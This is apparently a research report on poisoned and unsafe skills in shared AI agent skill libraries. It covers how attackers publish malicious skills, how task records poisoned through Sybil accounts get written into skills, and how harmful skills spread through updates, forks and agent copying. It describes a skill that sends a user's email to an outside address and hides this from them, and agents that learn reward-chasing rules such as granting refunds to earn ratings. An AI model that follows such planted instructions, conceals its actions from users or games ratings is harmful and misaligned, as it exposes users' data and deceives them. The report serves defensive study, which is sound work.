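# Containing Poisoned and Unsafe Skills in Shared Agent Skill Libraries

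## What shared skill libraries are and how agents pool skills

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task on a computer by opening files, running commands and calling web services, reading the result of each step before choosing the next. A skill is a reusable package of instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads to do a particular kind of task, such as filling in a PDF form or planning a factory's weekly output. A skill library is a store from which one or more agents retrieve skills. People who wrote skills for their own agents soon began to publish them for strangers, and in 2026 several research groups built systems in which agents write and revise skills for each other without a person in between. In both cases, an agent acts on text and code from a source its user may never have heard of.

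### From a published folder to a running script

*Skills Catalog*, an internal catalogue at the software company Camunda, lists a spreadsheet skill called xlsx, which Anthropic publishes. The skill's description covers opening, editing and repairing spreadsheet files, and gives "cleaning messy data" as one of its uses.

On disk, such a skill is a folder. Agent Skills' *Specification*, the public definition of the format, requires only one file, SKILL.md. The file opens with a name of at most 64 characters and a description of at most 1,024, followed by instructions in ordinary prose. Optional subfolders hold scripts for the agent to run, reference documents, and assets such as templates or lookup tables. Anthropic introduced the format in 2025 and released it as an open standard that December. According to API Evangelist, a site that follows software interfaces, many other agent products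 have since adopted it, so one folder can now reach users of different agents.

A contributor is any person or agent that adds skills, edits or task records to a shared pool. To share a skill, the contributor uploads its folder to a registry, a public or company-wide catalogue from which others install skills. ClawHub is the registry for OpenClaw, a widely used personal agent. Each upload to ClawHub creates a new version record that nobody can alter. According to OpenClaw's *How ClawHub Works*, the public listing shows the skill's owner, files, change history, download and star counts, and security scan result. A user installs the skill with one command.

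From then on, the agent mostly decides which skills to use. When it starts up, it places the name and description of every installed skill in its system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. This uses about 100 tokens (fragments of words) per skill. If the user then asks for help with a disordered sales file and the model judges that a skill's description fits the request, it reads that skill's full SKILL.md, which the specification recommends keeping under 5,000 tokens. It opens the reference files only if the task requires them, and it follows the instructions on when to run the scripts.

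Those last steps matter most for security. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) describes a PDF skill with a Python script for extracting form fields, which Claude can run without loading the script into context. The model therefore doesn't have to see the code it executes. That code runs with the permissions the user has given the agent, so if the agent can read a folder of passwords, the script usually can too. The format also has an experimental field, allowed-tools, in which a skill's author lists tools that the agent may treat as approved in advance.

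A skill's written instructions are no safer than its code, because the model follows them. Anthropic warns that a malicious skill can direct Claude to send data elsewhere or take actions the user did not intend. It advises people to install skills only from trusted sources and to read every file in a skill from anywhere else. This is good advice for someone with five skills, but it is harder to follow with five hundred, and harder still when a program rewrites the library every night.

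### Skills that an agent writes for itself

*Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026) found that researchers use the word "skill" for at least six kinds of artefact, including program code, lessons in plain language, SKILL.md folders and small trained additions to a model's weights. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a useful common definition of a skill as a procedure together with a condition for when it applies, a condition for when it has finished, and an interface through which an agent can call it. Skills differ from tools, which each perform one fixed operation, from plans, which each serve one occasion, and from memories, which record what happened rather than how to act.

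Besides instruction skills like the spreadsheet folder, the most important kind here is the code skill, a program that an agent writes, tests and stores for its own later use. The best-known early agent with such skills is Voyager (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), which used GPT-4 to play the game Minecraft. GPT-4 proposed a task and wrote a program to accomplish it. The program ran in the game, and any error messages went back to GPT-4 for another attempt. A separate GPT-4 call judged whether the task had succeeded. If it had, Voyager stored the program in its library, indexed by an embedding of its description (a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text). If the task still failed after four rounds of rewriting, Voyager moved on to another. For each new task, it retrieved the five stored programs whose descriptions were closest to what it was trying to do.

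Voyager wrote its skill library for its own use, but Wang and colleagues also gave the library to a different agent, AutoGPT. They tested AutoGPT on four unfamiliar tasks, with three attempts at each. Without the library, it failed all twelve attempts. With the library, it succeeded four times, making a compass twice and a diamond pickaxe and a golden sword once each. The experiment was small and the success rate modest, but it showed that a skill written by one agent can help another, a finding that later work has built on. Voyager added a program to the library if it achieved its task, without checking what else the program might do along the way.

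### Registries of finished skills

The simplest way to pool skills is to publish them complete in a registry, which leaves the contributor's text unchanged and lets each user decide what to install. *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counted more than 40,000 skills on ClawHub, 90,000 on Skills.sh, 300,000 on SkillNet and 700,000 on SkillsMP. The same skill folder can appear in several catalogues, so adding these figures could count it more than once.

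Agents do better with tested skills from outside than with skills they write themselves. Jiang and colleagues cite results from SkillsBench, a set of tests for agent skills, in which curated skills raised agents' success rates by 16.2 percentage points on average, while skills that agents generated for themselves lowered them by 1.3. The self-generated skills tended to contain wrong or overly specific rules. But attackers can also publish to open catalogues, and in one campaign they placed nearly 1,200 malicious skills on a major marketplace.

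Another weakness of a registry is that its skills rarely change after they are published. An agent may spend an hour working out that a web service has changed its address, and the next user's agent will spend an hour on the same problem, because no process updates the published skill with what the first agent learned.

### Pooled trajectories: SkillClaw

SkillClaw, which a team at Alibaba built for OpenClaw-style agents, collects that lost experience as trajectories, or records of one agent's attempt at a task (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026). Each trajectory includes the user's request, every tool call, every error message and the final answer. The system records the intermediate steps because most faults in a skill show up only in the middle of the work. Users contribute trajectories just by using their agents as usual.

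A central server collects the trajectories from all users and groups them by the skill each agent used. If a skill worked for one user and failed for another, comparing their trajectories can help show where the skill breaks. An evolver, which is a language model that turns pooled trajectories or patches into new or revised skills, then reviews each group. SkillClaw's evolver can refine the existing skill, create a new one, or change nothing. It is instructed to keep whatever the successful attempts relied on and change only what is needed to address the failures. Trajectories in which the agent used no skill form a separate group, which the evolver searches for procedures worth turning into new skills.

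Overnight, the system tests each candidate against the current version on that day's tasks in users' idle environments. A model compares the two on task success and how stably each ran. If the candidate does better, it replaces the old version and goes to every agent in the morning, so a single evolver writes skills for the whole population.

Ma and colleagues tried this with eight simulated users over six days. Success rose from 22.73% to 34.55% in search tasks, from 11.57% to 21.80% in creative tasks, from 54.01% to 60.34% in social tasks, and from 24% to 32% in safety tasks. The nightly logs make these gains slightly less certain. Over the six nights and four categories, the evolver proposed new text 19 times, and the validator accepted it six times. The second half of the gain in search and all of the gain in safety came the day after a night with no new skill text, when a repeat test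 of the existing pool gave a higher score. Earlier revisions may have taken effect late, or the score may have varied by chance, and it is hard to tell which from eight users and six days.

The design also creates a privacy risk because SkillClaw uploads trajectories, which can contain anything the agent saw, including the contents of a confidential spreadsheet.

### Pooled patches: FederatedSkill

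One response comes from federated learning, a method for training one model on data held by many parties who do not want to hand it over. For example, several hospitals might want a joint model for reading scans. A server sends each hospital the current model. Each hospital trains it on its own patients' data and returns only the changes to the model's internal numbers, so the patient records never leave the hospital. The server averages those changes, updates the joint model, and sends it out again. Participants in federated learning are called clients, and they correspond to what this report has so far called contributors.

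Yang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *FederatedSkill*, apply the same arrangement to skills. Each client's agent attempts its tasks and keeps the trajectories at home. The client's own language model then reads a shortened trajectory, the current library and the outcome, and distils them into a skill patch, a proposed set of additions, edits and deletions to a skill library. A patch has four parts:

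- the full text of each file to add or replace, scripts included;
- a list of files to delete;
- the reward, a score for how well the attempt at the task went;
- one sentence explaining the change.

The server receives these patches along with a profile of each client, which names its language model and its harness (the program around the model that supplies its tools). It can also read the clients' skill libraries, but it never receives the trajectories or the tasks' input files. To measure how much private detail the patches still reveal, Yang and colleagues searched them for 1,123 sensitive items taken from trajectories. About 5% were recoverable, compared with 52% from a plain summary of the same trajectories.

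On the server, an evolver works in two stages. It first updates a table with a row for each kind of work and a column for each client. Each cell records whether the client can do that work, is just learning it, has a broken skill for it, or has no skill for it. The evolver also keeps notes on why particular clients fail. It then edits each client's library in turn, borrowing procedures from other clients' patches to fill gaps, and logs the source and reason for each change.

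Each client ends up with its own library because a patch has been shown to work only with the model and harness that produced it. According to the evolver's notes from one run, the client running Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Plus worked well with short numbered steps but poorly with the long, many-sectioned documents that suited the other two models. Copying another client's skill word for word would have given it the right procedure in a style that didn't suit it.

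Yang and colleagues compared this with a version that wrote one global skill per family of tasks. Personalised libraries did better by 9.8 to 12.2 percentage points, depending on the model, but that margin comes from only five of the twenty task families in their benchmark. Sharing itself helped far more in those five families than across all twenty (14.35 points on average, against 5.82), so the advantage of personalising may well be smaller elsewhere.

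A single shared skill can work when the clients resemble one another. *FedSkillGit* (Lan, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave ten clients the same kind of task and the same model, and merged their edits into one document. Every client then scored the merged version on private test questions, and the server published it only if the combined score did not fall. This beat separate learning in all nine pairings of model and dataset, by 4.3 points on average. The result is compatible with FederatedSkill's finding because FederatedSkill's evolver has to handle agents that differ from one another, as a public skill pool would.

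### What contributors gain, and what else they receive

FederatedSkill gives the clearest measure of what clients gain by joining such a pool. In its tests, each client began with an empty skill library and revised its skills as it worked through 166 office and planning tasks, grouped into twenty families. Three identical clients, all running the model GLM-5 in the agent program Claude Code, averaged a 45.8% success rate when they pooled their skills, compared with 37.4% when each worked alone.

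Mixed groups gained less. The average improvement was 5.82 points when the three clients ran different models in the same harness, and 4.82 points when their harnesses differed as well. A 4.82-point gain is about eight more tasks solved per client, out of 166. In this most mixed group, the cost per solved task also fell by 11% to 37%.

A production-planning task shows how pooling skills can help. The task gave the agent a single starting figure that combined overdue work with new demand. A client running the model Kimi K2.5 on its own counted the demand twice and failed. It followed a skill that put the check of the total after the table was built, which was too late to help. In the shared pool, the Qwen client had already met a similar problem and written down how to split the figure, at first only for one particular week and two rounds later as a general formula. A single user's work probably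 would not have produced this formula in time. The evolver passed it on to the Kimi client, which then solved the task. Across all nine tasks in the family, Kimi succeeded on four alone and eight in the pool.

Some clients got worse at some tasks. In the group with mixed models, Kimi's success at auditing distribution centres dropped from 75% to 50%, a loss of two tasks out of eight. In the group with mixed harnesses, Yang and colleagues traced another loss to a reference file that the GLM-5 client had written. The file matched standard field names to the terms of particular trades, such as retail categories and schools, and the evolver copied it into Kimi's library. When Kimi had to compare two lists of data-centre hardware, a trade the file did not cover, it used generic field names instead of the ones the task asked for, and the checker rejected its answer. The Qwen client, which had never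 received the file, read the field names from the task and succeeded. GLM-5 had the file but still solved all eight tasks in the family.

The mapping file, which nobody meant to be harmful, is a mild instance of an unsafe skill, one that causes harm through error, weak security or bad goals, without an outside attacker. A poisoned skill is one that someone has deliberately made harmful. The two need separate names because the intentions and some of the remedies differ, but both spread the same way. The evolver that copied a useful formula from Qwen to Kimi also copied a bad lookup table from GLM-5 to Kimi. The grounds for copying each were similar at the time, since both came from a peer and neither had yet failed for any agent. The mapping file also shows that a skill's harmfulness can depend on which agent receives it, which makes it hard to certify a skill once and for all.

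FederatedSkill has little protection against deliberate poisoning, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. They assume that every client is trustworthy and leave malicious or poisoned patches to later work, calling a defence a critical next step before real-world deployment. The protocol does reject file paths that would reach outside the skill library, but this only limits where a patch can write, not what instructions its files can contain. The evolver's instructions also favour adopting a patch whole when its reward is perfect, although they prefer a client's own patch to a peer's in case of doubt. The client that wrote the files also reports the reward, and the server cannot check it because it has neither the task nor the trajectory.

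## How harmful skills get into a shared library

Every shared library relies on some form of trust in its contributors. FederatedSkill relies on the rewards its clients report, a registry on the people who publish skills, and a system such as SkillClaw on the task records its users send in. Attackers have exploited the trust placed in publishers, and researchers have tested whether task records can be exploited too. Registries and systems like SkillClaw also depend on honest contributors to notice when their own work is unsafe, but contributors often miss it.

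### Skills that attackers publish

The simplest route is to upload a malicious skill to a public registry and wait for people to install it. OpenClaw's registry, ClawHub, became the best-known case in early 2026. The security company Koi reported in *ClawHavoc* (2026) that the researcher Oren Yomtov and an OpenClaw agent examined all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones (about 12%), all of which Yomtov validated. They traced 335 of these to what appeared to be a single campaign, which Koi named ClawHavoc. *Hundreds of Malicious Skills Found in OpenClaw’s ClawHub* (Underhill, 2026) reported the count on 3 February.

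The ClawHavoc skills were disguised as things people look for. They included 111 supposed cryptocurrency tools and 57 supposed YouTube utilities, and another 29 had names very close to ClawHub's, to catch people who mistyped it. The skills' documentation looked professional and listed another program to install first, which was malware that steals passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets.

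By 16 February, Koi had found 824 malicious skills among more than 10,700. The number of malicious skills had more than doubled in two weeks, but their share had fallen below 8%. Other groups reported quite different figures. Bitdefender estimated that about 17% of the OpenClaw skills it analysed in the platform's first few weeks carried malicious payloads, according to Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat research team. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) lists 76 confirmed cases on ClawHub. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) credits that figure to the security company Snyk and gives the number of skills scanned as 3,984, a share of just under 2%. It also cites a count by another company, Antiy, of 1,184 malicious skills in one coordinated campaign.

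These totals differ partly because ClawHub was growing so fast. It had fewer than 3,000 skills at the start of February 2026 and has since passed 64,000. The counting rules also differed. The 76 cases include republished copies of the same skill but leave out many skills that a scanner had flagged and nobody had yet had time to review. A few prolific accounts can also change a total sharply from one day to the next. Two accounts had published 81% of the 703 malicious skills that Guo and colleagues collected from public registries and sharing sites.

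A much larger academic audit found a far lower rate. In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 98,380 skills in January 2026 and confirmed 157 of them, or 0.16%, as malicious. They searched the skills' text and code automatically for suspicious patterns, which left 4,287 candidates. They ran each candidate for up to 60 seconds in an isolated container stocked with fake passwords, and recorded what it read, changed and sent. In 762 cases, they saw at least one warning sign. Two researchers independently reviewed these cases and counted a skill as malicious only if both found the evidence at least probable. The registries have since removed all 157 malicious skills.

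Koi's first rate is about 75 times as high as this one, partly because the two groups looked in different places. Liu and colleagues took their skills from skills.rest and skillsmp.com, not ClawHub. Those two sites mainly index skill folders from public code repositories. A programmer doesn't have to submit a skill for it to appear there, so the sites probably list many folders that people wrote for their own projects, which increase the total without adding any attackers. ClawHub's skills came from people who chose to upload them to a new and popular marketplace, where an attacker could expect to find users.

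Single campaigns account for even more of the gap. Without the 335 ClawHavoc skills, Koi's audit would have found six malicious skills among 2,522, or 0.24%. One attacker also dominated the academic sample, publishing 85 of the 157 confirmed malicious skills, each imitating a different commercial brand. Without those 85, the sample's rate would be 0.07%, and the two rates would differ by a factor of about three. Koi's 12% therefore mostly reflects how many skills one group uploaded before anyone stopped it, and is a poor guide to how many contributors are attackers. Users also can't estimate their odds of installing a malicious skill from any of these rates, because the rates are based on listings rather than downloads.

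Estimates also depend on the standard of proof. Koi could recognise a ClawHavoc skill from its documentation, which closely resembled that of hundreds of others. Such a skill might do nothing in a 60-second test, because the harm begins only when someone installs the other program. Liu and colleagues describe their 157 as a lower bound. To estimate how many they had missed, they reviewed 413 of the 4,130 candidates that the test had not confirmed. About 2% were attacks that needed several sessions to unfold, which would add roughly 80 skills to the total if the same share holds for the rest. Another 93% contained triggers that had stayed dormant during the test. If every such skill were malicious, the overall rate would be about 4%, but a dormant trigger is not proof of malice. Leaving aside anything the first search overlooked, the true rate in this collection is between 0.16% and 4%, and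 the evidence doesn't allow a much narrower estimate.

Liu and colleagues identified 632 harmful elements in the 157 confirmed skills, with 84.2% in the written instructions in SKILL.md and only 8.5% in scripts. One email skill told the agent to copy every message to an outside address and not to mention this to the user. A person reading those instructions would probably have objected, but an agent treats them as part of its job. Another skill differed from a legitimate one by only three lines.

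Registries' own checks don't reliably stop malicious uploads. *MalSkills* (2026) reports that a search of seven registries flagged 620 skills, and manual review confirmed 400 of them as malicious. Three of the registries, including ClawHub, claimed to screen for security problems, yet the search found 262 previously undisclosed malicious skills in those three.

By default, agents also do a poor job of keeping harmful skills out. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) hid malicious code in copies of eight popular software projects and asked agents to turn them into reusable tools. Across 371 samples, the most cautious of six models refused only 7.28% of the time. When the researchers told that model to assess each project's safety first, it refused 69% of the time. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

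### Skills written from poisoned records

Registry operators can inspect the skill files that people upload. In a system such as SkillClaw, however, an attacker can get a harmful skill into the library without uploading one. The attacker uses the service like anyone else and contributes task records (trajectories), and the evolver writes the harmful skill from them. *When Experience Becomes Instruction* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calls this attack PoisonedEvolution.

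The assumed attacker is an ordinary contributor who can read the skills in the library and submit a small share of the records, perhaps through Sybil identities, which are many accounts secretly run by one party. The attacker can't see other users' records, the system's filters or the evolver's instructions, and can't edit any skill.

The attack must meet three conditions to work: inclusion, attribution and realisation. Inclusion means that the attacker's records pass the system's filters and reach the evolver. Attribution means that the evolver treats the planted behaviour as a useful lesson rather than an accident or one user's habit. Realisation means that the behaviour survives summarising and merging and ends up in the skill's text.

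Chen and colleagues consider attribution the main obstacle. If an agent deletes the original spreadsheet after finishing its work in one session, the evolver will probably ignore it, but if the same step appears in three successful sessions, it starts to look like good practice. An evolver has to rely on repetition to distinguish a method from a fluke, and an attacker can easily produce that repetition.

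Chen and colleagues tested the attack on SkillClaw's spreadsheet skill. In each trial, the evolver received 30 records, three of them from the attacker. The attacker's records were meant to plant one of four harmful behaviours: leaking confidential data, deleting source files, fetching software from an untrusted source, or switching off safety checks. Six models served as the evolver, with 25 trials for each model and behaviour, and the behaviour got into the skill in 546 of 600 trials (91%). GPT-5.4 wrote it into the skill in 70 of 100 trials, while DeepSeek-V3.2 and the larger of two Qwen3.5 models did so in all 100. The attack also worked when the evolver had to write a skill from scratch, succeeding in 490 of 600 trials across four models.

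Chen and colleagues then varied the number of records, using a single evolver.

| Attacker's records | Total records | Attacker's share | Trials in which the behaviour entered the skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 3.3% | 5 of 25 |
| 2 | 30 | 6.7% | 21 of 25 |
| 3 | 30 | 10% | 25 of 25 |
| 3 | 10 | 30% | 25 of 25 |
| 3 | 100 | 3% | 22 of 25 |
| 1 | 100 | 1% | 0 of 5 |

An attack's success seems to depend much less on the attacker's share of the pool than on whether the evolver meets the planted behaviour more than once. One planted record in 30 and three in 100 are both about 3% of the pool, but the first succeeded in 20% of trials and the second in 88%. Adding honest records gave little protection, at least up to 100, because they didn't mention the planted behaviour and so didn't contradict it. The number of trials was small, but the jump from 5 to 21 successes when the attacker adds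 a second record is too large to put down to chance.

Trace2Skill was harder to poison. It uses separate analysts for successful and failed attempts, and merges their findings in several stages before writing a skill. When the attacker supplied three of the 30 records, all three of them failed attempts, the harmful behaviour entered the skill in 369 of 600 trials (61.5%). The drop varied widely by type of harm. Advice to switch off safety checks succeeded in 146 of 150 trials in SkillClaw, more often than any other kind of harm, but in only 28 of 150 in Trace2Skill. Chen and colleagues suggest that an analyst looking for the cause of a failure has little reason to conclude that weaker checks would have fixed it. File deletion still succeeded in 124 of 150 Trace2Skill trials. A filter that blocks one kind of harm in one system might miss the same harm in another.

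Chen and colleagues measured whether planted behaviours entered the text of skills, not whether they caused damage. The behaviours were inert, pointing to dummy addresses, temporary folders and toy settings, and the actions that the skills described were never run. A trial counted as a success if the new version of the skill contained the behaviour and the old one did not. The researchers also switched off two optional parts of SkillClaw, one that judges the quality of each session and one that tests a new skill before release. The release test rejected most of the changes proposed in SkillClaw's own trial, so fewer poisoned skills might reach users than the 91% suggests. However, the test checks how well a skill works, and a poisoned skill can work well. With one of the poisoned skills, the agent solved 20 of 100 ordinary spreadsheet tasks, compared with 18 when it had no skill at all. The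 difference is too small to show that the skill helped, but there was no sign of a failure that a test of task success would catch.

Other studies suggest that the problem extends beyond these two systems. *SkillJack* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that two more systems also turned poisoned experience into lasting skills. *EvoSkill Injection* (2026) reports success rates of 43.5% to 54.6% within four attempts against AutoSkill, which builds skills from a user's conversations with an agent.

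*Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) follows the harm further, to the point where an agent uses a harmful skill. In one example, a user asks a coding agent to add a small automatic script that sends a file of private settings to a team address, and to save this as the standard procedure. The agent complies, and the evolver stores the procedure as a skill. Much later, someone asks only for the standard scripts in a fresh copy of the project, and the agent sends the private settings out again. Without the saved skill, the agent handles the same request safely.

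Mao and colleagues built 25 sequences of this kind, each with 21 tasks: nine written by an attacker, nine related but harmless, and a final three harmless ones in a new session. Only the skill library carried over between tasks, so any change in the agent's behaviour had to come from it. They tested 21 combinations of agents and skill-evolution methods, including SkillClaw. All 21 combinations wrote unsafe skills, and 15 of the combinations caused harm in the new session. In the baseline runs for testing defences, agents retrieved an unsafe skill in 35.3% of the new tasks and did harm in 21.3%. Half of the tasks the evolver learned from were malicious, a much heavier exposure than in Chen and colleagues' tests, so a public pool with a few bad contributors would probably see less harm.

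An attack would probably be easier in FederatedSkill, because the harmful instruction would already be in the form of a skill and could arrive with a perfect score. But in all these systems, the library's own evolver writes the resulting skill, so a user who checks where it came from will find a legitimate source. Chen and colleagues therefore propose checking how many independent contributors support a pattern before a skill adopts it.

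### Unsafe skills from honest contributors

Many harmful skills involve no attacker. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an earlier audit with the same lead author as the study of 98,380 skills, gives an idea of how common such skills are. It examined 31,132 skills from December 2025 and found that 26.1% had at least one security weakness. Its detector combined fixed rules with a language model's judgement. On 200 skills that experts had labelled by hand, 86.7% of the skills it flagged had a weakness, and it caught 82.5% of the skills that had one. Allowing for such errors, the researchers put the true share between 23% and 30%.

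Liu and colleagues warn against treating all of the 26.1% of skills with problems as malicious, and they divide these skills by severity. In 12.8% of all skills, the only problems were ones that usually come from carelessness, such as installing the newest version of some outside software, whatever it contains. A further 8.1% had features that could be careless or hostile, such as sending data to an outside address. The remaining 5.2% had features that the researchers thought strongly suggested malice, such as disguised code or hidden instructions. Even these skills may not all be malicious. When the researchers reviewed the 87 riskiest skills by hand, they found clear signs of malicious intent in only 23.

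Both audits drew on the same two websites, about a month apart. One group of researchers labelled 5.2% of skills as likely malicious, and the other confirmed that 0.16% were malicious. The collections were not identical, but most of that thirtyfold difference must come from the standard of proof. The 26.1% figure is the one to use for how many skills deserve a closer look, and the 0.16% figure for how many are proven attacks.

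Skills that came with scripts had weaknesses more often than those with written instructions alone (40.6% versus 24.2%). Recent maintenance made no measurable difference to how often skills had weaknesses. A contributor who updates a skill every week may be adding features without reviewing its security.

Agents that write their own skills and tools make the same kinds of mistakes. Shao and colleagues use the term "misevolution" for cases where an agent's attempts to improve itself lead to harmful results. In one experiment, they had a coding agent repair real software and write down strategies for later use. The agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before this work, but only 54.4% after three rounds, when it could see its strategies. The strategies came from ordinary programming work, and nobody had tried to corrupt them.

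In another experiment, agents built a tool for an everyday task and then faced a similar task that carried a security risk. For example, an agent might write a tool that unpacks archive files and later use it on an archive designed to overwrite files elsewhere on the computer. Eight models behaved unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average. Each of the 25 cases targeted a known weakness, so this figure does not measure how often agents go wrong in daily use. In roughly half of the unsafe cases, the tool was sound but the agent failed to make the checks that the new situation required.

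In one example, an agent wrote a tool to remove personal details from customer data, using a fixed list of items such as names and phone numbers. It later used the same tool on medical records, but the tool left in ages and postcodes, which someone could use to identify the patients. A reviewer who had tested the tool on customer data could reasonably have approved it. A shared library can make such a tool available to agents in other fields, where no one has tested it.

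Ratings can also teach an agent harmful rules. Shao and colleagues simulated a customer service agent that learned from its past cases over 100 rounds. It behaved safely until about round 60. Shortly before that, it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds lead to high ratings. It then gave refunds too freely. This can happen even if the customer is not an attacker. An evolver that selects skills by their ratings could pass such a highly rated rule on to every agent in the pool.

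A skill can be harmful even if it contains no mistakes. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (Zhang, Shen et al., 2026) tested agents with ordinary, useful skills on both harmless and harmful requests. Across five models and three sets of tests, the skills raised the success rate on harmless tasks and the rate of unsafe actions on harmful requests by 10.3 percentage points each. In one case, a simulated household robot refused to microwave a phone when it had no skills, but when given general instructions for household tasks, it noted the danger and microwaved the phone anyway.

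Zhang and colleagues found that a better source of skills did not solve the problem. Skills written by experts raised the rate of unsafe actions by 12.7 points. After an evolver spent 100 steps improving skills on harmless tasks only, agents' performance on those tasks rose by another 9.6 points, and their rate of unsafe actions rose by another 4.9. Agents acted unsafely more often when the skills matched the request: 53.4% of the time, compared with 43.4% for agents given random skills from the same library and 39.1% for those given unrelated text of the same length. The most likely explanation is that clear instructions for a job make an agent more willing and able to do it, whatever the job is for.

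Screening for bad intent misses all of these cases because it looks for signs that a contributor is hiding something. It works reasonably well on attackers, who usually are hiding something. In the audit of 98,380 skills, 73.2% of the confirmed malicious ones did things that their descriptions gave no hint of. An honest contributor's unsafe skill usually does what its description promises, and its author may have a long and blameless record. The audit excluded careless skills by definition, so its rate of 0.16% doesn't measure how common they are.

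A screen for intent can also block legitimate skills. In the smaller audit, Liu and colleagues' detector flagged 67.4% of skills for security testing, because such skills have to search for passwords and probe for weak points. The researchers reviewed 60 of the flagged skills by hand and found that about two thirds were legitimate tools. To catch careless skills and keep useful ones like these, a reviewer has to consider what an agent will do when it follows the instructions, what data it will use, and who will make the request. Even a careful reading would not have been enough for the skills in Zhang and colleagues' tests, because the harm came from requests that users had not yet made.

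## How a harmful skill spreads from agent to agent

A harmful skill in a shared library can reach other agents in four ways. Many agents can retrieve the same entry, a server can send a changed version to agents that already use the skill, people can copy the skill's folder into their own repositories, and an agent that has read the skill can write a new one modelled on it. Deleting the skill from the library protects agents that fetch it each time they need it, but it leaves every copy in place, and both people and agents make copies that the library has no record of.

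### One entry that many agents retrieve

A harmful skill can do widespread damage without multiplying, because agents choose skills largely by their descriptions and a broad description can match many kinds of work. In *EVOMAL*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) planted eight harmful skills among 232 ordinary ones and looked up the five best matches for each of 153 programming tasks. The planted skills made up about 3% of the library, but at least one appeared in the top five for 78.4% of the tasks. For another 347 tasks less related to the planted skills, the figure was still 61.7%.

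An attacker's share of the skills in a library is therefore a poor predictor of how many agents will encounter them. But Mao and colleagues' tests showed that encountering a harmful skill doesn't always lead to harm.

If every agent reads skills from one central store, the operator can end exposure to a harmful skill by deleting its entry. But with most public registries, installing a skill puts a copy on the user's computer, and that copy stays there after the listing is removed.

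### Updates to a skill that agents already use

In SkillClaw, a poisoned revision that passed the overnight test would reach every agent the next morning, including those whose users had never contributed a record about that kind of task. There is less evidence from real attacks for this route than for the others, but one case comes close.

*Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain*, an August 2026 report by the security company Zenity, describes an attack that used copies of legitimate skills. In July 2026, an attacker cloned the source code of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, into a repository with a nearly identical name. The cloned skills appeared on the registry skills.sh on 5 July as harmless, unchanged copies. Six days later, the attacker altered them so that agents would run malware that stole passwords and access keys. The listings kept their names and existing install counts.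 A reviewer would have been right to approve the skills on 5 July, but that approval would not have covered the malware added on 11 July.

By 2 August, the registry had counted more than 1.7 million installs for this family of skills, but Zenity points out that this is not the number of victims. The counters don't separate one user from another, and many of the skills referred to each other or came from the same repository, so one person could account for several installs. The total also includes installs from before the change. Measuring how far the harm spread through updates would require the number of people who installed the harmless version and later received the harmful one, which install counters don't record.

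The same attacker uploaded two malicious packages to PyPI, the main public catalogue of Python software. Defenders spotted one in under two hours and the other within an hour. But the harmful skills stayed up for three weeks, until Zenity reported them to the hosting companies, which removed them within 12 hours. Anyone who had already installed one still had to remove it by hand, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*.

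### Copies that people make

People who want to adapt a skill usually copy it and edit the copy. *Latent Reuse in Agent Skills* (2026) examined a snapshot of the marketplace SkillsMP with more than 2 million listings, four times as many as six months earlier. Skills there and on GitHub, the code-sharing site where many of them originate, don't list the skills they were derived from, and registries don't track this either. An operator who deletes a harmful skill therefore has no list of the skills derived from it.

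Since July 2026, an attacker has published fake "improved" versions of popular skills on GitHub that work like the originals but also install a password stealer on Windows computers. The security company AIR, which named the campaign TrojanPony, counted 487 public repositories still carrying the malware on 26 November. Of these, 413 were forks, which are copies of a repository under someone else's account, and they stayed online after the attacker's own account had gone. Zahn's *Fake Claude Code skills install a Windows password stealer* reports that one of the fake skills was still listed on skills.sh on 29 November.

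These figures come from one security company and count copies, not infected computers. Bots may have made some of the 413 forks. According to ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026), bots made 50 copies of a fake computer game that carried the same malware. If so, careless programmers contributed less to the spread than the fork count implies, but defenders still have to find 413 repositories instead of one.

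The other 74 repositories, none of them forks of the fake skills, included the fake game, its copies, and 20 repositories that belonged to a real developer. The attacker had altered those 20 using a stolen access token, the kind of credential this malware steals. Each programmer who installs a fake skill may therefore give the attacker a way into more repositories, including ones that other people have trusted for years.

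A copied skill also doesn't receive later repairs to the original. In *How Agent Skills Evolve*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) followed 84,200 skills on GitHub and found that most received little maintenance after their creation. They included only skills with more than three recorded changes, so the typical skill probably gets even less. When developers did edit a skill for security reasons, a scanner rarely showed a lower risk afterwards. The study didn't cover copying, but someone who had copied an unsafe skill would have to notice the author's repair to the original and repeat it by hand. Most people probably wouldn't do this, given how little maintenance skills get in general.

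### Agents that copy what they read

An agent that writes its own skills may copy code from existing ones, because a similar tool is a convenient starting point. Unlike forking a repository, which a person has to decide to do, this copying may be a routine part of the agent's work. Wu and colleagues tested whether harmful code would also be copied.

They used six open-weight models, which anyone can download, from six developers, ranging from 22 billion to about 1.6 trillion parameters. The 153 tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real problems reported in public software projects. For each task, the agent read the five skills that best matched it, as in Voyager, then wrote a reusable tool and stored it as a new skill. The researchers counted the new skill as infected if it reproduced what they had planted.

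All six models produced infected skills, on 20.3% to 41.8% of tasks. Eight planted skills led to between 31 and 64 new infected ones in a single pass through the tasks. Nearly every copy also ran its harmful code, in a sealed environment with fake passwords. The agent never executed a planted skill in any of the runs; reading one was enough to produce infected copies. Because the agent gave each copy a new name, a blocklist of the planted skills' names would have missed them all. A check that looks only at what outside contributors submit would have missed them too.

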